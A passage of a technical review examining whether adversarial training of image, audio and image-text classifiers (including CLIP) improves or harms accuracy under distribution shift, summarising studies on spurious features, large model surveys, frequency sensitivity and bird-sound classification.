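They present this as evidence against the claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious correlations. They add that the large, visible features in their tests may differ from the imperceptible ones that earlier researchers blamed.

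### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

In the linear regression model, ordinary training with unlimited data already gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only leave their weight at zero or raise it. The theory therefore cannot explain why ℓ∞ training reduced some networks' reliance on spurious features. In a January 2026 study, Wang, Pan and Wang analysed a model in which even the best ordinary classifier uses the spurious feature.

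The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is Gaussian and centred at yμ1, so it predicts the label imperfectly. The spurious feature is centred at yμ2 in a share ζ of the training examples and at −yμ2 in the rest. The share ζ measures the severity of the correlation, and is 0.95 for a dataset like Waterbirds. A feature's separability is its squared centre divided by the noise variance, and is higher for features that make classification easier. Distribution robustness here means accuracy on balanced data, where ζ = 0.5.

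Adversarial training is hard to analyse because it recomputes the attack at every step, so the researchers use a two-stage proxy. They train a linear classifier on clean data, perturb the training set once against that fixed classifier, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They measure the effect of the perturbations as the second classifier's accuracy on balanced data minus the first's.

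With a budget of 0.01 and noise of variance 1, they found the following:

- Under a severe correlation, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can lower balanced accuracy when the spurious feature is the more separable one.
- Under a moderate correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations raise balanced accuracy over a broad range of separabilities.
- Under a severe correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations can still raise it if the core feature is the more separable one.

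A simplified classifier that weights each feature by its average signal towards the correct label gives a rough explanation. The core feature's average is μ1 and the spurious feature's is (2ζ − 1)μ2. With μ1 = 1 and μ2 = 2, the averages at ζ = 0.7 are 1 and 0.8. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers them to 0.9 and 0.7, which cuts the spurious weight from 80% of the core weight to 78%. At ζ = 0.95, the same attack lowers the averages from 1 and 1.8 to 0.9 and 1.7, which raises the spurious weight from 1.8 times the core weight to 1.9 times.

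An attack that lowers both features' averages by the same amount shrinks the weaker feature's average by a larger proportion. An ℓ2 attack lowers the average more for the feature with the larger weight, so in this classifier both averages shrink by the same proportion and the balance between the features does not change.

The improvements are probably small in practice, because the budget is a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues describe their study as covering smaller budgets than the earlier work, so the two results mostly do not conflict. All their checks use artificial data with two features, on which adversarial training with a fresh attack at every step gave much the same pattern as the proxy. A few ℓ2 settings also showed scattered gains, which the researchers attributed to noise.

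They also note that separability is hard to measure in real images. This makes the theory hard to apply to Waterbirds, where the correlation is severe. The theory predicts that ℓ∞ training will do harm if the background is easier to classify than the bird, and that it may help if the background is harder. The mixed results of the ℓ∞-trained networks do not show which is easier.

### Other tests on real images

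Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested 89 ImageNet models in *Spuriosity Rankings*, the largest comparison of reliance on spurious features. They sorted the images in each class by the strength of cues that people had marked as spurious, such as water in photographs of otters. All the models did worse on images without these cues, such as otters on land.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) identifies spurious cues by examining the features of an adversarially trained network. It reports that these cues also mislead other classifiers, and that every model trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet depends heavily on them.

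The gaps for individual classes were also highly correlated across the 89 models. The researchers conclude that bias depends far more on the training data than on the training method, which would make adversarial training a secondary cause. Retraining a model's last layer on images without the cues also closed most of its gap with little compute. This suggests that the features usually still contain the core information, and that labelled target data that breaks the correlation can repair much of the damage.

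More recent work shows that a network can be robust without relying heavily on the background. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies inverse adversarial training, a variant that also uses images altered to make the network more confident in the right answer. On ImageNet photographs, this variant made the network pay more attention to backgrounds than standard adversarial training did.

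They then compared ways of correcting it, using the same architecture and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Inverse adversarial training reached 62.6% clean accuracy and 40.2% under AutoAttack. Their earlier method, which subtracts the background's whole contribution from the network's outputs for the altered images, reached 65.9% and 41.7%. A newer method that estimates for each image whether the background helps or misleads, and subtracts accordingly, reached 67.1% and 42.9%.

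Backgrounds are not always misleading. When Luo and colleagues deleted them from 50 images per class, robust models lost accuracy on many classes but lost little or gained on others. The comparison does not include an ordinary network. Its accuracies come from standard test images, so it doesn't show how accurate the corrected networks would be on images with changed backgrounds.

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) perturbed each training image until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, gave it that class as its label, and trained a new network on the perturbed images alone. Any success the new network has on clean images has to come from information in the perturbations. Adversarial training, by contrast, keeps the correct label.

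On Waterbirds, the new networks classified about 86% of clean test images correctly. Their accuracy on the worst group, meaning the hardest combination of bird and background, was 56.6% with ℓ2 perturbations and 61.7% with ℓ∞ perturbations, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training. The perturbations therefore carry misleading cues along with useful ones. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.1% when the perturbations also had to look like plausible members of the new class.

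Adversarial training is not always harmful when images change. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained networks did better under artificial corruptions on four of five sets of medical images (60.9% against 27.7% on retinal scans, for example). However, those corruptions leave the relation between cue and label intact.

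### Penalising only the misleading direction

Weight decay and ℓ2 attacks penalise sensitivity in every direction, which moves weight onto the spurious feature in the two-feature example. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) compared a uniform penalty with a targeted one in *Shortcut Invariance*. Their network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, each trained to track a separate property of the image. They then add noise to each number in proportion to its correlation with the label.

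One test of this approach used coloured digits. The label says whether the digit is below five, but is wrong for a random 25% of the images. Colour matches the label in 90% of the training images and in only 10% of the test images. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored about 10% on the test images. Adding noise of equal strength to every number brought no improvement. Targeted noise raised accuracy to between 65% and 70%, close to the 75% that a classifier using only the digit's shape can reach.

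Pal and colleagues show that their method penalises the Jacobian and the network's curvature in each direction in proportion to that direction's squared correlation with the label. Their derivation uses the same kind of expansion that links ordinary noise to the Jacobian penalty. Regularisation helped in this experiment only when it acted on the right feature. The penalties that Xu and colleagues tested, and the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues, do not distinguish the right feature from the others.

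The gains on photographs varied. With features from a pretrained network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% under ordinary training to 87.3%, about the same as the 86.7% of an older method that gives extra weight to examples the network first gets wrong. When the training set contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the method reached only 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, accuracy at unseen hospitals rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs.

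The method assumes that the feature most correlated with the label is the misleading one. This holds for the coloured digits because they were built so that colour agrees with the label more often than shape does. When colour carried no information about the label, the method had nothing to correct, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 74.4% to 68.8%.

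## Surveys of many models across many shifts

Waterbirds and the coloured digits each test one kind of shift, usually on a few networks. Surveys measure robustness and accuracy on shifted data for dozens or thousands of models and look for a correlation between the two. A correlation can show whether robustness is a useful guide for choosing among existing models, but not whether making a model more robust would change its accuracy on shifted data, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and clean accuracy.

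### Holding clean accuracy fixed

Suppose a survey of invented models finds these correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

- robustness and accuracy on shifted data: −0.6
- robustness and clean accuracy: −0.8
- accuracy on shifted data and clean accuracy: 0.9

The −0.6 makes robustness look harmful. But the robust models here have low clean accuracy, and models with low clean accuracy do badly on shifted data. If that were the only link, the correlation between robustness and shifted accuracy would be −0.8 × 0.9 = −0.72. It is −0.6, so the robust models do better than their clean accuracy predicts. The partial correlation measures this:

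(−0.6 − (−0.8 × 0.9)) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.9²)) = 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 0.46

Among models with the same clean accuracy, the more robust ones therefore tend to be more accurate on shifted data. Both numbers are correct. But if adversarial training caused the loss of clean accuracy, that loss is part of its effect on anyone using the model, and the +0.46 leaves it out.

The partial correlation is also fragile, and adding or dropping a few models could change its sign. Clean accuracy accounts for 81% of the variation in shifted accuracy, and robustness accounts for about a fifth of the remaining 19%, or about 4% of the total. The partial correlation would be zero if the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy were 0.75 instead of 0.9.

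### 31,000 fine-tuned networks

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, applied a similar adjustment to more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks. They grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks, where the datasets within a task share the same labels but differ in, for example, whether the images are photographs or sketches. They took nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on one dataset at a time and tested them on others from the same task, which gave 172 pairs of training and test datasets.

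For each pair, they compared the networks' ranking on some measure, such as error under attack, with their ranking by error on the shifted dataset. Clean error on the fine-tuning distribution was the best guide, with an average rank correlation of 0.49. Error on artificially corrupted images came close at 0.44. They then fitted a line predicting shifted error from clean error and checked whether each measure predicted the variation the line left unexplained. The score for corrupted images fell to 0.01. Accuracy under attack, already a weaker guide than clean accuracy, added "marginal to no information".

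This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because the surveyed networks varied little in robustness. The starting networks were standard ImageNet releases, none labelled as adversarially trained. The attacks had ℓ2 budgets of 0.001 and 0.02, and the larger is 1/150 of the budget of 3 that Salman and colleagues used for many of their robust networks. Wenzel and colleagues showed that small differences in sensitivity among ordinary networks do little to predict performance under natural shifts. Networks trained to resist much larger attacks could behave differently.

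Their adjustment also understates any remaining link between robustness and shifted error, because it removes the influence of clean accuracy from shifted error but not from the robustness measure. In the invented example, it would give 0.28 instead of 0.46. The understatement is worst when clean accuracy and the robustness measure nearly coincide, as they probably do when robustness is measured as accuracy under a tiny attack.

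Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data less reliably than Miller and colleagues had found. For some tasks, including one that mixes drawings and photographs of household objects, shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy along a clear curve. On simulated pictures of car interiors, networks with nearly identical clean accuracy differed widely on shifted data. On camera-trap photographs, the networks either failed on the new location or showed no pattern. Adjusting for clean accuracy achieves little on the last two tasks because there is no trend to remove. The best predictor overall was accuracy on another shifted dataset from the same task.

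The survey also gives some support to the regularisation account. Fine-tuning with stronger data augmentation generally raised accuracy on natural shifts, corrupted images and attacked images, and the gain was larger when labelled images were scarce. But Wenzel and colleagues speculate that large pretrained models are unlikely to overfit the fine-tuning data, and advise against reducing a model's capacity to improve generalisation. If they are right, narrowing the set of functions a model can learn is not useful in itself, and augmentation helps because of the particular functions it rules out.

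### 706 robust models

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 models trained to be robust, the kind missing from that study, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Of these, 187 came from earlier published work. The 23 dataset shifts were the 15 standard corruptions and four alternative test sets for each source dataset. The evaluation also covered six types of attack not used in training, including attacks with a larger budget or a different norm, and attacks that recolour an image or bend it slightly.

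Their main result is a strong linear relation between robust accuracy before a shift and robust accuracy after it. The published version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), keeps this as a headline finding. For CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the fitted lines are:

- on corrupted images, robust accuracy = 0.79 × original robust accuracy − 4.2
- on the alternative test sets, robust accuracy = 0.64 × original robust accuracy − 6.3

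A model that withstands attacks on 60% of the original test images would withstand them on about 43% of corrupted images and 32% of images from the alternative sets. A model with perfect robustness on the original images would average only 66% robustness across the two kinds of shift, if the fitted lines held that far.

Both sides of this relation measure accuracy under attack, so the result means that a more robust model usually stays more robust after a shift. The dispute over transfer is about a different question, whether a more robust model is also more accurate on shifted images that have not been attacked. Li and colleagues also compared robust accuracy on the original images with ordinary accuracy on shifted ones. They saw no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet.

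A smaller selection of the same models can give a very different impression. Li and colleagues list 20 of the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models individually. Across those 20, robust accuracy on the original images correlates at 0.88 with ordinary accuracy on the shifted ones. But robust accuracy also correlates with clean accuracy, at 0.90, because the best recent models have improved on both, and clean accuracy correlates with shifted accuracy at 0.995. Holding clean accuracy fixed changes the 0.88 to about −0.4, the reverse of what happened in the invented example. The −0.4 deserves little weight because clean accuracy leaves only 1% of the variation in shifted accuracy to explain, and the 0.88 is no better as evidence that robustness helps.

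The same list includes two models trained to handle corruptions instead of attacks. One has 94.8% clean accuracy, 0.2% robust accuracy and 80.4% accuracy on shifted data. The corresponding figures for the most accurate of the 20 robust models are 95.2%, 69.5% and 79.1%. Robustness to attacks is therefore not necessary for high accuracy on these shifts. The comparison favours the first model, though, because half of the shifted score comes from corrupted images, which it was trained to handle.

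Adversarial training made clean accuracy a better guide to accuracy under noise. Clean accuracy accounted for 84% of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, but almost none among ordinary ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise damages ordinary models by very different amounts, while adversarial training gives all models some protection and so makes them more alike.

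They found that adding a penalty called variation regularisation to adversarial training made models more robust on shifted data than the fitted line predicted, but less robust on the original data. The regularisers that Xu and colleagues tested had a similar effect, improving performance on shifted data relative to the source while lowering performance on the source.

### Shape preference and other biases

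Utrera and colleagues suggested that robust networks transfer well because they prefer shape to texture. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested whether such preferences predict accuracy without retraining. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods, including augmentation, adversarial training at several budgets and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image.

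The test of shape preference uses images with conflicting cues, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. The score is the share of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score 0.96 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21.

Across all 48 networks, those with a stronger preference for shape had lower accuracy on ImageNet and similar test sets. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other renditions rose with shape preference up to a score of around 0.5 and then fell. Among the other networks, shape preference correlated moderately with accuracy on renditions and not significantly with accuracy on the other kinds of test.

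Gavrikov and Keuper also tested reliance on fine detail by removing the smooth, large-scale content of images, leaving patterns that people can hardly recognise. Networks that could still classify some of these images tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks, though the gains levelled off quickly. Adversarially trained networks could classify almost none of them, and even the best network recognised only 9% on average.

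Adversarial robustness was uncorrelated with most of the other benchmarks. ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the average of the other benchmarks, excluding adversarial attacks and images repainted in artistic styles.

The survey therefore undermines shape preference as a general explanation, but it is less informative about adversarial training. All the adversarially trained networks shared one recipe and differed only in the attack. As the attack budget grows, shape preference, reliance on coarse detail and loss of accuracy tend to change together, so comparing these networks cannot show which of them matters. The results also do not test Utrera and colleagues' claim about transfer after retraining.

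### Training on several domains and testing on another

Training the same architecture with and without attacks avoids some of these problems. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) did this with ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They fine-tuned each network on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested it on a domain it had never seen, such as sketches. For the adversarially trained networks, half of the loss came from unaltered images and half from images attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

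The table gives accuracy (%) on unaltered images. The last column is the relative score that Xu and colleagues use, computed from the other four.

| Dataset | Source, ordinary | Source, adversarial | Unseen domain, ordinary | Unseen domain, adversarial | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs and artwork) | 94.7 | 92.8 | 80.2 | 75.3 | −3.1 |
| OfficeHome (household objects) | 77.1 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 52.2 | −1.7 |
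| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 84.3 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 69.2 | −0.8 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 86.7 | 71.6 | 44.1 | 27.5 | −1.5 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour images) | 97.5 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the unseen domain in all five datasets. On the first four, accuracy fell more on the unseen domain than on the source domains, so even the relative score, which rises when source accuracy falls, is negative. On Camelyon17, the loss of 2.2 points is smaller than the spread between runs. TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, gave even lower accuracy on four of the five unseen domains and almost the same accuracy on VLCS.

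Robustness mostly carried over to unseen domains. On PACS, the adversarially trained networks withstood AutoAttack on 76.0% of source images and 56.7% of images from the unseen domain, while ordinary networks withstood it on less than 2% of images in either domain. The exception was Terra Incognita, where robust accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.0%.

Alhamoud and colleagues say their results differ from those of Salman and colleagues because their own networks were not retrained on the target domain. That is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the last layers on the unseen domains to see whether the ranking changed. Salman and colleagues' 2020 ImageNet networks were also trained on adversarial examples during pretraining, whereas Alhamoud and colleagues used such examples only during fine-tuning.

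### Noise and fog

An average over many shifts can hide large effects in opposite directions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports separate results for each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, using a wide residual network. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over the five strengths of each corruption. "Noise" means training on images with added Gaussian noise. "Filter" means applying a fixed filter that removes fine detail before the image reaches the network. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, and this version leaves out the brightness and contrast changes that the test also uses.

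| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise | Filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 83.1 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
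| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points on both kinds of noise shown and by 23 on glass blur. It made no difference on motion blur and lowered accuracy by 17 points on fog. The network also lost 9 points on unaltered images, which explains part of the fog loss and could explain all of the 5-point loss on contrast. In an earlier study that Yin and colleagues cite, adversarial training reduced accuracy much more on the strongest contrast change, from 85.7% to 55.3%.

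Adversarial training raised mean accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it worsened mean corruption error, the benchmark's usual score, from 100 to 108. This score divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios as percentages. The ordinary network makes few mistakes on brightened images, so an increase in error from 5% to 13% there counts as a ratio of 2.6 and outweighs large gains on harder corruptions.

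Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies for fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. Noise therefore swamps fine detail first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on coarse content. This helps against corruptions that damage fine detail, such as noise and many blurs, but fog and contrast changes act mostly on the coarse content the network relies on.

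Adding one wave pattern at a time to the images showed that the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. When the added noise contained only very low frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

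The filter is the most informative comparison for the regularisation account because it involves no attacks, yet it beat adversarial training on average and on every type of blur. This result fits the resolution experiment of Salman and colleagues. It suggests that, on this benchmark at least, methods of discarding fine detail that need less compute can provide much of the benefit of adversarial training.

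Frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, expecting it to cope with fog. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not the low frequencies that carry most of a natural image.

Later work supports the idea that the kind of regularisation matters more than the amount. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes penalties that control which frequencies a network responds to. On ImageNet-C, the penalty that favoured low frequencies did best on blur, while one that spread sensitivity over a broad range of frequencies did well on weather and digital corruptions, a difference that regularisation strength alone would not predict.

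*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports even narrower gains. Its "adversarial" images are ordinary corrupted ones, not worst-case attacks. Transformers fine-tuned on blurred images improved on blurred images and barely changed on noisy ones, and those fine-tuned on noisy images showed the reverse. If both kinds of training taught a network to ignore fine detail, training on either corruption should have helped with the other. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise helped with some blurs, so transfer between corruptions may depend on the architecture or on whether the network starts from pretrained weights.

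Robust models from after 2019 are also still weak on fog. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the robust accuracy of ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models fell by an average of 30 points under fog and 32 under contrast changes, compared with 9 under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, a 10-point gain in robustness on the original images corresponded to a gain of only about 1 point under fog.

Recent training methods that try to recover the lost clean accuracy could help separate the two causes of the fog problem. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of a network on unaltered images and another on attacked ones, and periodically average their weights. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods, and strong transfer to unseen perturbations. If lost clean accuracy causes most of the damage under fog, networks trained this way should lose much less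 accuracy in fog than older robust networks. If reliance on coarse content is the cause, the loss should remain even when clean accuracy recovers.

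## Studies of sound, text and image-text models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, and much of it depends on properties of photographs, such as how much fine detail they contain. Most of these classifiers were also trained only on ImageNet. Recent studies cover sound recordings, text, and models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

### Bird song

The clearest gain outside photographs comes from *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025). The networks were trained on focal recordings, in which someone has captured a single bird clearly, and tested on soundscapes, which fixed sensors record in the field, with background noise, different equipment and several birds singing at once. Each network was tested on the same species it was trained on, so only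 the recording conditions changed.

The researchers turn each five-second clip into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, so that an image network can classify it. One of their two models is a ConvNeXt with an ordinary linear head. The other, AudioProtoPNet, uses the same feature extractor but classifies a clip by its similarity to learned examples of each species, called prototypes.

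The study compares two kinds of attack for use in training. An output-space attack changes the spectrogram to raise the classification loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. An embedding-space attack changes the spectrogram so that the extractor's features point in a different direction, regardless of the effect on the prediction. Both use a single step and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, on spectrograms rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

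The table gives average precision on unaltered soundscapes, averaged over species. The score is high when clips that contain a species rank above those that don't, with a maximum of 1. The rows run from the largest estimated shift between training and test recordings to the smallest.

| Test recordings | ConvNeXt, ordinary | Output attacks | Embedding attacks | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | Output attacks | Embedding attacks |
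|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Europe | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Hawaii | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
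| Average | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The largest average gains, both for AudioProtoPNet, are 0.04 (10.5% in relative terms) with output-space attacks and 0.03 (7.9%) with embedding-space attacks. Heinrich and colleagues trained each model five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so the table doesn't show the spread between runs, and differences of 0.01 mean little.

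The effects on other measures are smaller or mixed. With output-space attacks, the share of clips where the ConvNeXt's top guess was a species present in the recording rose only from 56% to 57%. On the High Sierra Nevada recordings, it fell from 61% to 53%.

Gains tended to be larger where the estimated shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for embedding-space attacks and 0.43 for output-space attacks. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.79 with only seven datasets. The European recordings have the third-largest shift, yet no model gained more than 0.01 on them.

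Robustness also improved, but from a very low level. Under a ten-step output-space attack with a budget of 0.01, AudioProtoPNet kept roughly a fifth of its average precision after ordinary training and a third after output-space adversarial training. At budgets of 0.05 or more, every network lost over four-fifths of its average precision, even those adversarially trained at 0.1. Their adversarial training had used only one-step attacks, which Roth and colleagues argued does not generally protect against attacks with many steps. Protection against embedding-space attacks was much better. At a budget of 0.05, AudioProtoPNet kept about a fifth of its average precision after ordinary training and nearly two-thirds after output-space adversarial training.

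The study has no matched non-adversarial regulariser, so it can't establish that the attacks caused the gain. Ordinary training already included background noise, coloured noise and masking of parts of the spectrogram, so the gain comes on top of those augmentations. But besides attacking the input, the adversarial recipe does three things that ordinary training doesn't. It penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked clips, adds random noise to the weights while generating the attacks, and shifts each layer's weights by up to 0.5% in a direction that raises the loss.

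The tests used to choose the attack budget suggest that the extra parts of the training matter. On a separate set of soundscapes from the Powdermill reserve in the eastern United States, the ConvNeXt scored 0.47 after ordinary training and 0.54 after training with embedding-space attacks, whether the budget was 0.1 or 0.001. An ordinary ConvNeXt keeps about 99% of its average precision under an embedding-space attack of size 0.001, so training against such a weak attack is unlikely to have produced the whole gain of 0.07.

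With output-space attacks, the smallest budget gave a gain of 0.06, and the best gain was 0.09. The weight perturbation is the most likely source of the gain that the attacks don't explain, since it regularises the network whatever happens to the input. The consistency penalty may also contribute. The published formula reuses the classification loss for this penalty, so the penalty is above zero even when the two predictions agree, unless both are certain. It can therefore push the network towards confident predictions without any attack. Training with the weight perturbation alone would separate these explanations.

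### Image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images paired with text from the web. Training teaches its image encoder and text encoder to produce similar outputs when an image and a text belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This also works for classes it was not trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The sentences replace the classification head, so CLIP needs no retraining on the target.

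CLIP is easy to attack, and researchers usually respond by fine-tuning its image encoder on attacked images from one labelled dataset and testing it on other datasets. The standard method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match each attacked ImageNet photograph with the sentence for its class.

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods on 14 datasets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy (%).

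| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 62.0 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT (TeCoA, kept close to CLIP's original predictions) | 54.3 | 33.9 |
| FARE (no labels, keeps attacked features near clean ones) | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| AdvFLYP (web images and their texts) | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP with two added penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 |

Every method lowered accuracy on unaltered images. TeCoA was less accurate than the original CLIP on all 14 datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the robust ResNets of 2020 had gained most. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 70.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.2% to 40.1% on CIFAR-100. The largest loss was on Food-101, from 83.8% to 55.8%.

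Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on the target datasets without reducing it on the source, as PMG-AFT shows. CLIP fine-tuned with PMG-AFT on ImageNet classified 61.7% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, against 59.8% for the original CLIP. On four variants of ImageNet (artistic renditions, sketches, ObjectNet's household objects, and photographs chosen because standard models fail on them), average accuracy fell from 41.9% to 32.7%. The relative score used by Xu and colleagues is about −11 for PMG-AFT, mostly because of the nine-point loss on the targets.

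Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, include ordinary fine-tuning without attacks as a comparison, which Xing and colleagues' table lacks. They fine-tuned the same version of CLIP on Tiny ImageNet (64×64-pixel images) and tested it on 16 datasets, including Tiny ImageNet itself. The table gives accuracy (%) on unaltered images.

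| Image encoder | Average of 16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 59.9 | 87.4 | 60.4 | 82.9 | 65.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8 | 88.7 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 41.6 |
| TeCoA | 47.0 | 66.8 | 41.0 | 52.8 | 36.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.2 | 82.8 | 52.3 | 70.5 | 56.8 |
| Fu and colleagues' method | 57.8 | 90.7 | 64.8 | 75.1 | 50.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average by 5.1 points and TeCoA lowered it by 12.9, so about two-fifths of TeCoA's loss would probably have happened without any attacks. TeCoA did much worse with larger attack budgets, averaging 36.9% at 4/255 and 30.1% at 8/255, compared with 59.9% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

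The averages in the two studies are not comparable. Fu and colleagues report 19.4% for unmodified CLIP on Caltech-101, while Xing and colleagues report 86.2%, which suggests that they matched labels or images differently. Their robustness figures depend heavily on the attack, and the average for their own method is 35.2% against a ten-step attack but 11.4% against AutoAttack.

One method uses the fact that images designed to fool one CLIP model often fail to fool another with a different architecture. It trains the first model to match the predictions of a second, unmodified CLIP. The first stage of training uses a low learning rate. The second uses a much higher one, but moves the weights halfway back towards their first-stage values before each pass through the data. Without the first stage and this adjustment to the weights, average clean accuracy was 52.3% instead of 57.8%.

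The fine-tuned model beat the original CLIP on both CIFAR datasets but did worse on Food-101 and Flowers, a pattern similar to that of the 2020 ResNets. The source and CIFAR images are both small, so fine-tuning may have adapted the encoder to enlarged, blurry pictures. Some of the gain could also come from the teacher, which is a stronger model than the student.

### Why CLIP loses breadth

Adversarially training a ResNet from scratch on ImageNet changes which features it learns, but it has no pretrained features to lose. CLIP starts with features for a far wider range of images. Fine-tuning it on one dataset rewards only the features useful for that dataset, so the others can change or disappear. Tahir and colleagues' linear model loses unused features in the same way.

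Results from Xing and colleagues suggest that the narrowness of the fine-tuning data matters more than the loss function. AdvFLYP, which uses CLIP's original matching loss on a million image-text pairs from the web, kept 54.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 51.4% for TeCoA. Using a matching loss on ImageNet, with the usual fixed sentence for each class, gave 51.7%. Accuracy on clean and attacked images rose steadily as they added more web images.

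One penalty added to AdvFLYP keeps the features of attacked images close to those of the clean images and to those of the original CLIP. On its own, it raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% but barely changed robust accuracy. A different penalty, on changes in the predictions, raised robust accuracy from 34.9% to 37.4% but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

The feature penalty is a regulariser in Xu and colleagues' sense, but it works by holding the model near a good starting point. Weight decay would instead pull CLIP's weights towards zero, away from what it has learned. Their theory doesn't distinguish between the two.

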